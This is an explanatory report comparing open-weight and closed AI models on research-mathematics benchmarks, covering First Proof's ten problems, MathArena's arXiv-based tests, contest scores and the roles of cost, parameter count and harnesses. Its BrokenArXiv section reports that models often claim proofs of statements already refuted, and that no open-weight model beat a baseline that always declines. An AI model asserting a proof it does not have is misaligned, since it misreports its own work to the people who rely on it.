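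Four of the five systems included a harness, which is software that calls a model many times, divides up the work and checks the results. The models in the table come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

| System | Underlying models | Web search | Solved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and four other closed models | yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | yes | 7 |
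| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | yes | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | no | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | no | 0 |

Ten problems are enough to distinguish the top of this table from the bottom, but not systems with neighbouring scores. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89% for GPT-6 Astra and from 0% to 28% for Humanize. The difference between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance. Siege's score partly reflects the five problems it declined. It solved three of the five it attempted.

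Every answer from Humanize contained major errors. Reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading closed model of December 2025. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so on these problems it trailed the closed models by at least seven months. First Proof contrasts this with the lag of about four months that the research group Epoch AI measured in May across general AI benchmarks.

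A lack of money or parameters does not explain the zero. Humanize cost about $2,000 and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. Kimi K3 is about four times the size of DeepSeekMath-V2, with 2,800B parameters, 104B of them active, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some parts write proofs and others criticise them. Running it cost $1,888, about 52 times as much as running GPT-6 Astra alone, and produced two more correct answers. First Proof also reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. This is weak evidence of improvement because, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes, both the problems and the scoring rules had changed.

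### MathArena's research questions

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, covers more models and more questions than First Proof. Dekoninck and colleagues retired its contest tests when the best models came close to full marks, and replaced them with three tests built from newly published papers:

- **ArXivMath** asks for a final answer that a recent paper established, often to a question that had been open.
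- **BrokenArXiv** asks for a proof of a claim that a recent paper has refuted. A model earns full credit for pointing out that the claim is false, two thirds for admitting that it has no proof, and nothing for claiming a proof.
- **ArXivLean** requires a computer-checked proof in Lean.

The first two tests get new questions every month, which limits contamination. The table averages scores from their August, September and October 2026 editions. The overall score covers all three tests, with estimates for any questions that a model did not attempt.

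| Model | Type | Overall (%) | ArXivMath (%) | BrokenArXiv (%) | ArXivLean (%) | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 80.6 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 35.8 | $1.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 75.3 | 82.6 | 77.3 | 47.2 | $3.92 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 62.1 | 84.4 | 47.9 | 39.6 | $11.49 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 54.3 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 17.0 | $3.70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | open-weight | 40.5 | 42.5 | 48.7 | – | $0.41 |

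Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model in First Proof's test, is the best open-weight model here but scores 26 points below GPT-6.1 Sol. Dekoninck and colleagues place it between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, four to six months behind the best closed model. It also costs more than three times as much per problem as GPT-6.1 Sol.

A model that always declined to give a proof would score 66.7% on BrokenArXiv, and no open-weight model scored higher. Closed models also claim false proofs. Gemini 4 Argon scored 14 points lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro on this test, despite a large lead on ArXivMath.

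Dekoninck and colleagues also used distillation to specialise a very small model, Qwen3.5-2B. They generated almost 6,000 questions from older papers, had a 35B Qwen model answer them, and tuned the small model on the answers. It improved by 2.8 points at finding answers on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points at telling true statements from false ones. The ArXivMath gain was much smaller than the gains that specialised training produced on MATH in 2024.

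The retired contests can still show differences between smaller open-weight models. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on HMMT '26 Feb* (2026) lists scores on the February 2026 HMMT contest. GPT-5.5 scores 97% on this contest in MathArena's tests.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | HMMT, February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 80B | 3B | 79.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30B | 3B | 75.5 |
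| Intellect-3 | 106B | 12B | 72.3 |
| ZAYA1 | 8B | 0.7B | 71.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119B | 6B | 70.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 32B | 32B | 50.6 |
| Trinity Mini | 26B | 3B | 36.9 |

Across these developers, neither total nor active parameter count predicts the score. ZAYA1 is level with Mistral Small 4, which has 15 times as many parameters, and the model with the most active parameters comes second to last. The top five are within sampling error of one another, since MathArena's version of this contest has only 33 problems. Wizwand collects scores from other sources, so the test conditions may also have differed.

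### Why the gap depends on the test

Open-weight models were about four months behind on general benchmarks, four to six months behind on MathArena and at least seven months behind in First Proof's test. The differences probably have several causes.

First, when progress is fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. The top score on MathArena's current tests rose from a little under 20% to 80.6% in a year, or about 20 points every four months. A model that is four to six months behind should therefore trail by 20 to 30 points, which is roughly how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trails. However, fast progress does not explain why the lag was longer in First Proof's test.

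Proofs also leave less room for error than short answers. Suppose a proof needs 40 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the proof with probability $0.99^{40}$, or 67%. At 95% per step, the probability is 13%. In practice a model can find and repair its mistakes, but small differences in reliability still compound over a long argument.

MathArena's older results show the same effect:

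| Model | Type | Short-answer contests (%) | USAMO 2026 proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 92.3 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 78.3 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open-weight | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 72.5 | 51.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | open-weight | 66.1 | 44.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 16 points on short answers and by 38 on proofs. DeepSeek lists the model's base version at 1,600B parameters, so small size does not explain its weakness on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 fell even further than the open-weight models, which suggests that the difficulty lies in writing rigorous proofs and that some closed developers solved it earlier than others. The USAMO has only six problems, so the smaller differences in that column mean little.

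A test that is too hard for all the models can also hide a gap between them. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) asked models to prove lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians use as steps, from new research papers. In September 2025 GPT-5 proved 12.3% of about 240 lemmas and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 proved 11.9%. Each model judged its own proofs, and experts confirmed about four fifths of those they checked. By 2026 the best model scored 40.8%, high enough for a gap to show.

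General benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at its release, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Such an index averages many kinds of task, and its tests are well known, so developers can train for similar questions, which they can't do for new research problems. There is no direct evidence that this explains Kimi K3's result.

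Finally, the setup of Humanize, First Proof's only open-weight entrant, may have held it back. It had no web search, and its team ran the model on their own servers. Dekoninck and colleagues have found that such details can matter a great deal. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 20 to 200 for a set of programming-based maths problems, DeepSeek-V3.2's score doubled from 25% to 50%, while closed models gained less. Humanize's zero is therefore good evidence against that system but weaker evidence against open-weight models in general. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027 to find out how the open-weight ones fail.

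### Inferring size from these results

None of the closed models here has a published parameter count. Their lead could come from more parameters, better data, more reinforcement learning or more computation per answer, and the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Price is a poor guide to parameter count because it depends on answer length, hardware efficiency and the developer's profit margin as well as active parameters. GPT-6.1 Sol's lower cost per problem therefore does not show that it is smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Li's questions about obscure facts are another rough guide, since recall rises with total parameters among open-weight models, but a closed model could differ from that trend for reasons other than size.

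The open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2,800B parameters and solved none of the ten First Proof problems, so a very large parameter count is not enough for research mathematics. If the scores reported for SU-01 are right, an open-weight model can also reach Olympiad gold without being that large. These results do not show that size has stopped mattering, because First Proof did not test a smaller version of Kimi K3, and a larger model trained like SU-01 might do better than SU-01.

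Differences between harnesses make comparisons harder still. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven problems. Of two systems that used it as their main model, MerLean, which also used GPT-6.1 Sol, solved four and ProofCouncil solved nine. Other models, spending and chance contributed to this spread as well as the harnesses. A similar gap between two unrelated systems could easily have nothing to do with their parameter counts.

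General closed systems, rather than maths-only models, produced the major proofs of 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and ten further results from OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) credits those ten to GPT-6 Astra. In October OpenAI released another 372 results from a single unreleased model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

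These achievements show what the best systems can do, but they are of little use for comparing models. Adamczewski and Bloom note that developers often don't disclose how many problems they tried, how much they spent or how much mathematicians helped. For a fairer comparison, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 open problems, with the same software and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. Measuring the effect of size would require running the same kind of test on several sizes from one model family, with problems easy enough for the smaller models to solve some.
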